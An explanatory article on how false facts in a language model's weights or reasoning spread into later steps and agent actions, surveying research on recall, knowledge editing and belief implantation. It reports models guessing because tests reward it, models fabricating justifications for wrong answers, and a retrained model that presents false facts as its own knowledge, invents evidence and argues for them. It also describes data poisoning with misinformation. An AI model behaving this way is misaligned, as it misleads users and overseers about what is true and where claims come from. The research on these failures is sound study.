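# How errors in a language model's recalled facts spread through multi-step reasoning and agent plans

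## What is a corrupted fact, and when does its effect count as silent?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. In the process, the weights come to store facts, such as the capital of France, Angela Merkel's native language, and the usual settings of a piece of software. The model constantly uses such facts when it answers questions or carries out tasks, mostly without looking anything up, and some of them are wrong.

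A reader can check a wrong fact in a one-line answer. A wrong fact is a bigger problem when it comes early in a long piece of reasoning, or in the plan of an AI system that can send emails and delete files, because all the later steps may depend on it. The error may spread through those steps, it may have no effect, or the model may correct it.

### From weights to actions

A stored fact is one that a model holds in its weights, as opposed to one that a user supplies in the prompt or that a tool fetches. Recall means producing that fact while answering, reasoning or acting. For example, a competent model continues the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". The text passes through a few dozen processing layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of what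 happens there, which has three stages. Early layers gather the whole name into the position of its last fragment. Further layers then load facts about Merkel from the weights into that position. Finally, at the end of the prompt, which carries the request for a mother tongue, the model extracts that one fact from the name's position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that extraction depends on this loading. Replacing the name's representation with one from an earlier layer, before as much had been loaded, cut successful extraction by up to half.

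Hochman and colleagues tested which layers load a fact. In two open models, they sent the name through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with activity from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent, and most had at least one alternative set of layers that also worked. So a fact has no single location in the model. Recall also doesn't return a source or date with the answer, and a false fact can be worded exactly like a true one.

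Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace becomes part of the model's input as it is written, so a fact written in step two is part of the input to step three. Some questions need several lookups, or hops. To give the native language of the person who governed Germany in 2010, a model must first recall who that was. If it recalls the wrong person, its answer can still be wrong even if it makes no mistake in the second hop.

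An agent is a model with tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a calendar. Its standard method comes from *ReAct* (Yao and Cao, 2022). The model writes a thought, chooses an action, and receives an observation, which is whatever the tool returned. The observation joins the text the model works from in the next round. The record of thoughts, actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, points out that this loop is attractive because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect its next thought without human intervention. Yao and Cao also describe an agent that did not correct itself this way. It failed a task in a text-based game because of a false sentence in its own trajectory, and completed the task after a person edited that sentence and one later thought.

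*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) writes the agent's loop as a set of equations that show where a false fact gets in. At step t, the agent has a goal g and a belief state bₜ, its working picture of the world. It uses these to form a plan, pₜ = Φ(bₜ, g), and then turns the plan into an action, aₜ = E(bₜ, pₜ). The world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives an observation, oₜ₊₁ = Z(sₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ). Because the belief state appears in all three equations, including the one for the observation, how the agent interprets new evidence depends partly on what it already believed. The loop therefore gives the agent a chance to correct a false fact but doesn't guarantee that it will.

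### How recall goes wrong

A fact is corrupted if what the model recalls is false, whatever the cause. Distinguishing the causes is useful because they require different repairs.

Sometimes the model never learned the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it failed to memorise. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for arbitrary facts like this, the error rate after the first phase of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. This lower bound assumes that the model's probabilities are well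 calibrated, which is more typical before the later rounds of training than after. Those later rounds could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but most tests give that answer no more credit than a wrong one, so a model scores better by guessing.

Other facts were true when the model was trained but have since become false. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, with web search switched on, for an itinerary in Normandy. It included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which will not reopen before October 2027. When asked directly whether the museum was open, the same model found the closure and suggested alternatives. Phukan and colleagues then tested models on requests for which an obvious candidate had recently died, such as a jury that needs a celebrated French actress. Even at high reasoning effort and with their providers' own search tools, the models scored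 a median of 27.5 points lower on these requests than when asked directly whether the person was alive. The false premise that the person is alive can affect the answer without appearing in the text, because a recommendation doesn't normally mention that the person is living.

A model can also accurately learn a false claim from its training text. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) mixed 100 passages based on the posts into other training text, where they made up less than 2% of the total, and then asked the model for summaries and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers,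 compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The sample is small and the results varied considerably across the three training runs (2, 5 and 8 of 12 answers), but each run had more such answers than any comparison run.

The people who wrote those posts weren't trying to corrupt a language model, but someone could do so deliberately. Researchers routinely plant false facts by prompting a model, editing its weights or training it further on invented documents. Implanted facts are useful in experiments because the experimenter knows exactly which fact is false. They can also be surprisingly hard to keep out. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), labelling the invented documents as false weakened the implanted fact only when the fact itself was highly implausible.

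The last possibility is that the right fact is in the weights but the model fails to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish this from plain ignorance. A model counted as encoding a fact if it could supply it when given the passage that leads up to it, a setting close to the one in which it had probably learned the fact. It counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer four questions without the passage, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse (for example, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The model answered each question eight times, and most of the gradable answers had to be right.

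The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them without a reasoning trace. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. With reasoning, the models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5 to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. Because the facts need only one hop, Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve facts it has already encoded rather than derive the answer.

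These figures need careful interpretation because the test for knowing a fact is strict, and a model that answers in one direction but fails in the other does not pass. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which training data covers about as well as any source. Refusals and other ungradable or half-right answers made up less than 5% of responses, so failed recall usually produced a wrong answer rather than a blank, which matters a great deal for agents. The instructions asked for a bare answer, which left little room to express doubt, but an agent filling in a date field on a form is in much the same position.

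### What a wrong step does next

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step of a correct trace, cut off the rest and made the model continue. They give working definitions of three things that can happen once a false statement is in the trace. In error propagation, the model builds on the wrong step and reaches a wrong result. In silent bypass, it ignores the wrong step without comment and still reaches the right result. In self-correction, it states that something was wrong and repairs it.

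Propagation is the easiest of these outcomes to recognise. Two people independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated. Bypass is much harder to distinguish from self-correction, because the distinction depends on what counts as acknowledging the error. Jia and Mu had a language model use four different sets of instructions to re-label the continuations that had not propagated the error, and the share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. The distinction is still real. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) separated recoveries that are acknowledged in the trace from those that are not, and found that conditions that made one kind more common made the other less common.

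Silent contamination is a narrower idea, with two tests. First, the model would have written or done something different with the true fact in place of the error. Second, nothing in the visible text marks the fact as doubtful, whether by a hedge, a stated confidence or a note to check. An agent that writes "I think it is 90 days, unconfirmed" and then acts on that wrong figure has contaminated its plan, but not silently. A contaminated plan that succeeds by luck still counts as contaminated, because neither test depends on the final result.

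To illustrate the tests, suppose an agent has to free disk space for a migration and put the old files back two months later. It recalls that the company's backup service keeps deleted files for 90 days, but the true figure is 30.

| Day | What the agent writes or does | Valid if the figure is 90? | Given the true figure, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalls that the service keeps deleted files for 90 days | This is the premise | False |
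| 0 | Concludes that no separate copy is necessary for a two-month gap | Yes | A copy is essential |
| 0 | Deletes the files; the tool reports success | Yes | The files survive until day 30 |
| 0 | Schedules the restore for day 60, with 30 days to spare | Yes, 60 is less than 90 | The restore comes 30 days too late |
| 60 | Calls the restore tool | Yes | The files no longer exist |

Every step after the first is sound if the first is correct. The case passes both tests for silent contamination because the agent would have made a copy or chosen an earlier date with 30 in place of 90, and it expresses no doubt anywhere in the record. If events run as in the table, the outcome is error propagation.

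The agent might instead write "90 days" in its first thought but schedule the restore for day 25, without comment, as though the figure had been 30. This would be silent bypass. The files are safe, but the false sentence stays in the record, where a later reader may pick it up. Or the agent might check the service's documentation before deleting anything, write that its figure was wrong, and copy the files elsewhere, which is self-correction. It could still correct itself on day 10 or day 29 by restoring the files early. After day 30, it could admit the mistake but could no longer recover the files.

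The tool returns "Deletion successful" whether the service keeps files for 30 days or 90, so the loop that is supposed to expose false expectations cannot expose this one until day 60, when an observation first contradicts the premise.

### Neither bad logic nor a lie

If the agent's logic were at fault instead, it would recall 30 days correctly and then conclude that a restore on day 60 falls within the period. Anyone who checks the steps one by one will find that mistake at the step where it occurs. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) distinguishes native errors, which are steps that are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are steps that are valid in isolation but build on an earlier false premise. In the backup plan, the recalled figure is the only native error, and the errors after it are accumulation errors.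 A reviewer who checks only whether each step follows from the last would approve the whole plan.

To deceive, a model would have to register internally that the figure is 30 and still write 90 in order to mislead. Deception and sincere error can produce identical text, but the activity inside the model may differ. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to treat any false fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They then used a tool that translates activity in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". False facts brought up such words well above the normal level in the original model, but no more than true facts did in the retrained model. This suggests that one model can process a statement as false while another processes the same statement as true.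 The evidence is weak, however. The original model rarely acted on the false facts, so for the main comparison Sutradhar and Roger had to run it on text that the retrained model had written. The absence of a few words also does little to show that a model is sincere.

A simpler check is to ask the backup agent, in a fresh conversation, how long the service keeps deleted files. If it answers 90, it is probably just mistaken. If it answers 30, it may have knowingly used the wrong figure in its plan, but the findings of Calderon and colleagues suggest it could also have known the right figure and failed to retrieve it when the plan needed it.

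## If a stored fact is wrong, do the conclusions that rest on it go wrong too?

Suppose the backup agent's weights actually store the false figure of 90 days. A person who believed that figure would also accept that the service can restore a file in May that was deleted in March. A language model won't necessarily draw such conclusions. It may have learned the right conclusion separately, or it may not recall the wrong figure when a question depends on it but doesn't mention it. Researchers study this by changing a fact inside a model and asking it about the consequences.

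### Two lookups in a single pass

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the linking entity, the answer to the first lookup and the subject of the second. If the model answers without a reasoning trace, Lennon's name never appears in the text, and both lookups must happen in a single pass through the layers.

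Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, worked out the order in which this happens. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six open models on samples of them. To see what a model had computed at a given position and layer, they copied its internal activity from there into a separate prompt that makes the model name and describe an entity. In questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the linking entity first became readable around layer 8, on average, at the end of the first-hop phrase (here, the word "Imagine"). The final answer became readable around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. The method found the linking entity at the end of the first-hop phrase in just 49% of those questions, so it gives only a partial view.

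A language model's layers run once, in a fixed order, so the second lookup can fail if the first finishes too late. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" may identify Lennon only after passing the layers that could supply his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They copied activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the computation continue, which gave the model more layers to finish the second lookup. This could correct up to 66% of the failures. That figure is an upper bound, because a question counted as correctable if any pair of layers worked.

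If a model combines two facts in this way, a wrong linking entity should produce a matching wrong answer. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CaKE* with prompts such as one asking for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. They replaced the internal activity for France with activity for China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. These swaps had the expected effect 85% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. An error in the first hop can therefore carry through to the answer without appearing in the text.

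### Why editing a fact often leaves its consequences unchanged

Knowledge editing, the practice of altering a chosen fact directly in a model's weights, often leaves some of the answers that depend on that fact unchanged. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, an edit changes Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom. The edited model gives the new country when asked directly, but it still answers "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of the country he was a citizen of.

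The best-known editing method, rank-one model editing, treats one weight matrix W in a layer as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k is the activity that reaches the matrix when the model processes a name, such as "Burj Khalifa", and the value Wk is what the matrix returns. The editor first finds a value v* that makes the model produce the new answer, and then replaces W with

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

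Here C summarises the keys from a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, so the name now brings up the new fact. For any other key q, the output changes by Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which is small if q has little in common with k. The edit therefore works when the right name appears in roughly the expected form, and should do very little otherwise.

In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's conclusions follow from an edited fact. They edited facts in GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, and had it answer two-hop questions without a reasoning trace. The edited fact was the first hop in 240 questions (if the world's tallest building is changed to the Eiffel Tower, the tallest building is in France) and the second hop in 359 (if the Burj Khalifa is moved to Spain, the tallest building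 is in Spain). The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the edit.

| Edited layer | First-hop fact, asked directly | Two-hop question using it | Second-hop fact, asked directly | Two-hop question using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

He and colleagues identify three reasons for these poor results, one of which is the order of the layers. The model can use a second-hop fact only if it is stored in a layer after the one where the model finds the linking entity, so the last column improves with depth. The model needs a first-hop fact early, so edits to first-hop facts work best in the lower layers. An editor can't know in advance which hop a fact will be used for, and a single copy can't be in the right layer for both.

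Deep edits are also sensitive to wording. When He and colleagues rephrased a prompt, the key for the same name changed, especially in later layers. The similarity between the two keys (1 means they point in the same direction) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. This helps explain why even direct questions often failed after a deep edit.

The remaining problem is that the new fact can be too strong. An edited model asked which country contains the tallest building may answer with the linking entity, "Eiffel Tower", rather than "France". After edits at layer 5, removing the linking entity from the possible outputs raised the number of right answers from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to 125 in the unedited model. In 46% of cases, the original answer was still among the model's ten most likely next words, which suggests that an edit outweighs the old fact rather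 than erasing it.

Average two-hop accuracy was 16.1% with the edit in layer 5 alone, and copying the edit into six layers at once raised it to 31.6%. But in a separate test of neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, the share that remained unchanged fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

The gap also appears in models other than GPT-J, which is old and small by current standards. On Llama 3 8B, Yao and colleagues found that rank-one edits gave 86.8% accuracy on single-hop questions and 17.6% on multi-hop ones. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found 61.5% and 12.5%, respectively, on GPT-2 XL, and called the results of such edits "orphaned facts". They also traced which parts of the smaller GPT-2 Large contribute to a two-hop answer, using a question that leads from the game *Crysis 2* to its developer, Crytek, and then to English. They found important components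 in the middle and late layers that the single-hop question about Crytek did not use, so an editor who looks only at the single-hop question will miss them.

### What writing the steps out changes

If the model writes a reasoning trace, it can name the linking entity before it attempts the second hop. The second lookup then starts again from the first layer with the name in the text, which removes the problem of layer order. The trace also supplies the key that an edit needs, because it contains "Burj Khalifa" where the question had only "the tallest building".

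*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's direct and step-by-step answers after editing facts from 3,000 multi-hop cases. The model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, has an internal table of entries that it looks up by short sequences of words, and the method changes facts by altering only that table. When the model answered directly, the method did about as well as ordinary further training. When the model reasoned step by step, the method was nearly three times as accurate as the strongest alternative. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate steps, which can contain the words that activate the altered entries.

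Some edits still fail when the model writes out its steps. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the strongest alternative to Cai and colleagues' method can't have scored much more than a third. Wording is probably part of the reason, because whoever edits a fact can't predict how the model will phrase its lookups as it reasons. On a test with rephrased prompts, models edited with the alternatives recalled the new fact at most 67% of the time, compared with 97% for models edited with theirs.

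A reasoning trace lets a reader see a wrong linking entity, but it also makes a previously isolated false fact more likely to affect the answer.

### Facts that a model can state but not combine

Altering a single matrix is a crude way to teach a fact. Fine-tuning, or further training on text that states the fact, can change weights throughout the model, so it might integrate the fact better. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, using invented characters so that the models couldn't have seen the answers before. Each pair of facts gave a character's spouse (Russ is married to Hay) and the spouse's birthplace (Hay was born in Showing). The researchers made 693 pairs and phrased each question in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training text also included two-hop questions with answers, to teach the models to combine facts. They then asked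 the models two-hop questions about the other 243 pairs.

The four models, which included GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts and could combine them if they wrote out the steps, but without the steps they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues tried forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but its accuracy stayed close to chance. Layer order therefore can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the models should have been able to combine some pairs in the original experiment, because about half would have been stored in the right order by luck.

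The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They could also combine one invented fact with one real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked about properties of that language, such as its creator, without naming it. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing any steps, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that needed both facts.

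Two explanations from 2026 account for different parts of this pattern. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer models from scratch on facts made of arbitrary symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, they kept failing however long the training lasted.

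Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the upper layers are trained. In a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word, so the upper layers aren't trained to take an entity the model has found internally and look up something else about it. In support of this, a linear formula could predict the final layer's activity from that of layer 5 almost perfectly for single-hop questions, but much less well for two-hop ones. This could explain why a real second fact helps. The original training text probably required the model to use facts about Scala in many combinations, but nothing required it to use Hay's birthplace.

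Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, studied two-step questions in which the first step uses a newly taught fact and the second uses one the model had already learned. After fine-tuning, a model can output that someone is now a citizen of Japan, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it often names the head of state of the old one. Shi compared the internal activity at the end of the phrase describing the country with the activity produced by reading the name of the new or old country. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the phrase was closer to the new country (or other new entity) than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and only 38% afterwards. The model had learned to produce the new name, but the layers that the second step depends on mostly still represented the old entity.

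On 213 questions of this type, fine-tuned versions of three models were right about 30% of the time, while the unedited models answered 51 to 54% of the same chains correctly with their original facts. On one form of the questions, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models scored between 21% and 28%. Replacing only the internal activity at the linking phrase with the activity produced by the new entity's name raised their scores to about 54%. A training method that directly targets this activity reached 71% on Qwen2.5.

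Shi's results also show that fine-tuning and weight editing fail at different hops. When the new fact was the last hop, fine-tuned models gave its answer 81 to 89% of the time, because that answer is the word fine-tuning had taught them to produce. AlphaEdit, a descendant of rank-one editing, gave it only 2 to 12% of the time when the question didn't name the subject of the edited fact, because the edit depends on that name. When the new fact was the first hop, AlphaEdit's rate rose to 46 to 53%.

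Yao and colleagues raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multi-hop questions to 57.3% by training it on practice questions that use the new fact. However, Shi found that this training was no better than plain fine-tuning when the new fact only linked the question to an answer the model already knew, so much of the apparent spread was the model repeating a word it had learned to produce in training.

### Facts that thousands of documents support

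Most natural errors come from more than one sentence. *Believe It or Not* is the most thorough test of false facts with much broader support. It uses the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. A deeply implanted fact affects tasks that involve it only indirectly, survives scrutiny, and produces internal activity in the model that resembles that of a true fact.

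The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The next group were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Subtle technical falsehoods included the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Egregious falsehoods, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of distance rather than the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

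The researchers compared three ways to implant each fact. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the most effective. For weight editing, they broke the false story into single-sentence claims and inserted them with AlphaEdit. The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on invented documents that treat the fact as true. A language model wrote 40,000 of these for each fact, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, all based on the same detailed background story. The researchers mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

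One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers could test its effects without asking about it directly. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to see whether the fact affected a practical task, and asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries, to test a causal implication. They also asked for a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from several guesses, of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Oven temperature affects that budget only through how long the ovens last, so the estimate could be wrong without mentioning 450°F.

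Prompting and training on synthetic documents both produced answers that usually agreed with the false fact on all three kinds of test, unless the fact was egregious. Weight editing mostly failed to do this. Training on synthetic documents could also change answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

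When challenged, models often gave up false facts implanted by prompting but mostly kept those implanted by training on synthetic documents, apart from some of the egregious ones. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact. In a third, a second model spent four turns of conversation pointing out contradictions. The trained models often tried to persuade their opponent, using details from the invented background story.

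More reasoning barely helped either. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and prompted it to consider whether its knowledge was reliable or contradicted anything else. They increased its reasoning in four ways, up to 1,200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but none consistently weakened the false facts. One trace about cakes described 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F. No more than 10% of traces first agreed with one version of a fact, true or false, and then switched to the other. For the more plausible facts, the switches were typically from true to false.

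These tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself, so they can't show what would happen if a model reasoned productively for much longer. Across models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones held the false facts at least as firmly as the smaller ones.

In the gravity case, the trained model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to critique a passage stating it. The model still had the knowledge it needed to reject the law, but did not use it in ordinary problem-solving. Asking a model to criticise its premises may therefore catch some false ones, but probably not the more plausible ones, which models typically failed to identify as false even in the critique test.

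Evidence from inside the model is similar. Probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones usually classified the implanted facts as true. Stricter probes, trained on implanted facts, detected most of the falsehoods but not the most plausible ones.

Further experiments help explain why synthetic documents work so well. Models generally began to adopt a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Clear, consistent support for the story mattered much more than whether the documents looked realistic, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them made no real difference. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but used only paraphrases of the background story, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions but applied the fact much less often in the indirect tests. This fits the results on two-hop questions, where models could also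 state a fact without being able to use it. It suggests that a fact spreads to other conclusions when the training text already shows it being used in many different ways.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a separate training run for every fact or set of facts. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about many facts. Each document came after its fact, which was given in the marked part of the prompt. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen, such as the claim that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. An answer counted only if it agreed with the false fact and did not mention the prompt as the source.

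On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model seems to have learned to accept whatever appeared in the marked place. On causal questions and Fermi estimates, its results came close to those of models trained on thousands of documents about the single fact being tested.

The original model's 9% is low partly because, when it did go along with a false fact, it almost always said where the fact had come from, which would let a reader check it. After retraining, the model often presented the false fact as established knowledge, and it sometimes invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true account as out of date.

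The retrained model held these facts less firmly than facts from dedicated training, and abandoned them more often when a user told it twice that reliable sources contradicted them. It also continued to cite the prompt fairly often in practical tasks, such as fixing code. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using a fact without naming its source, but they acknowledge that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning the source. The main test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, although the trend held at a lower level on facts from two public datasets.

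### How well do implanted facts represent natural errors?

All these experiments either plant a false fact or study how models combine true ones. A planted false fact spreads furthest into other conclusions when varied documents have supported it and nothing basic contradicts it. It spreads more easily still when the question or the reasoning trace names the fact's subject. If the model has learned the false fact mainly as the answer to one question, the model is more likely to keep reasoning from the older, true version.

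Some natural errors have support as good as 40,000 documents written to agree with one another. Until an outdated fact changed, real documents of every kind relied on it, and they may well have been more numerous and varied than any a researcher would generate. A model that still records a dead actress as living should therefore apply that error widely, which fits what Phukan and colleagues found with requests that implied the question without asking it.

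Popular misinformation is a less certain case. Tian and Rizoiu needed only 100 passages to get the false arson claims into some of a model's answers, far fewer than the thousands of documents needed in *Believe It or Not*. But their questions were about the bushfires themselves. A harder test would be whether the claim also affects, say, an estimate of the state's spending on fire prevention.

In one respect, tests with implanted facts may understate the strength of natural errors. The model already knew the true version of most of the 24 false facts. When it makes a natural error about an obscure subject, it may not know the true version, so checking its own answer would turn up nothing to contradict the error. Natural errors are also plausible to the model almost by definition, since it produces them without outside pressure. In *Believe It or Not*, the probability that the original model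 assigned to a false answer was a good predictor of how well the implanted fact would take hold.

Failed recall differs from a wrong stored fact because the right fact is still in the weights. It resembles the rank-one edits in which the original answer remained among the model's ten most likely words. A model with this problem could give the wrong retention period for a backup service in one place and correctly work out a consequence of the true period in another. Asking a second question, worded differently, therefore has a reasonable chance of exposing the error.

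Implanted facts are a particularly poor model of guesses. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different date each time it was asked for Kalai's birthday, so it had no single false date in its weights that could have influenced its other answers. An agent that needs such a date twice could easily use two different ones, but this is much less likely once it has written the first one down, because later steps can copy that date instead of guessing again.

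## What follows when a model states a false fact in its own reasoning?

A model that has written a false fact may reuse it in later steps, as the backup agent does. It may also make new false statements that support the first one, including some about facts it would have got right in another context. Researchers call this snowballing.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the answer was always yes. Another listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, and the answer was always no. The third asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the answer was again always no. Both models nearly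 always began with "Yes" or "No", which committed them to an answer before working anything out. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%.

Every wrong answer came with a justification. For example, GPT-4 gave John P. Hale as a senator from New Hampshire whose alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania. In a new conversation, it said that Hale's alma mater was Bowdoin College. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (One of ChatGPT's three percentages contains an arithmetic slip, and the correct average is 66%.)

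Only the senator questions test stored facts, because the prompt supplies the flights and primality can be calculated. GPT-4 got 435 senator questions wrong but, when asked separately about its claims, rejected 323 of them (74%). ChatGPT got 153 wrong and rejected 98 of its claims (64%). In the remaining cases, the models confirmed their claims. For example, GPT-4 confirmed the false claim that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth.

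When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, both models answered all 500 senator questions correctly. That score may overstate their improvement, since a model that had only become more likely to answer no would have done equally well. Snowballing continued on the other two sets, where GPT-4 got 58 of 1,000 questions wrong and rejected its own false claim in 55 of those 58 cases.

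Current models usually write a trace before they answer, so the original experiment is now mostly of historical interest. But early statements in a trace could mislead the model in the same way. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small models on 2,500 problems, mostly in mathematics. A much larger model found the faulty step in each failed trace and, if the error was factual, rewrote it as a separate question. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed on about a third of the problems. It answered the separate question correctly in 68% of those failures (59% with a different model as judge).

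This suggests that missing knowledge caused few of the failures, but it doesn't show that earlier steps caused the rest. A model that gets a certain step right four times out of five will usually get it right on a second attempt, whatever the context. Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that context matters, since adding irrelevant conditions to school-level maths problems cut the same model's accuracy from 90% to 75%, but those conditions were distracting rather than false. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model answers a question correctly without a reasoning trace but gets it wrong after writing one.

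### Why writing a trace usually improves recall

Such failures are the exception. On average, models recall more facts when they reason first, as Calderon and colleagues also found. In *Thinking to Recall*, a Google Research study, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and questions that mostly needed only one hop, so there was little to work out. Reasoning didn't help any more on the few complex questions than on the simple ones.

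Part of the improvement comes from extra computation, because each additional token gives the model another pass through its layers. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace was replaced with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses question templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit did not come just from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never fully matched a real trace.

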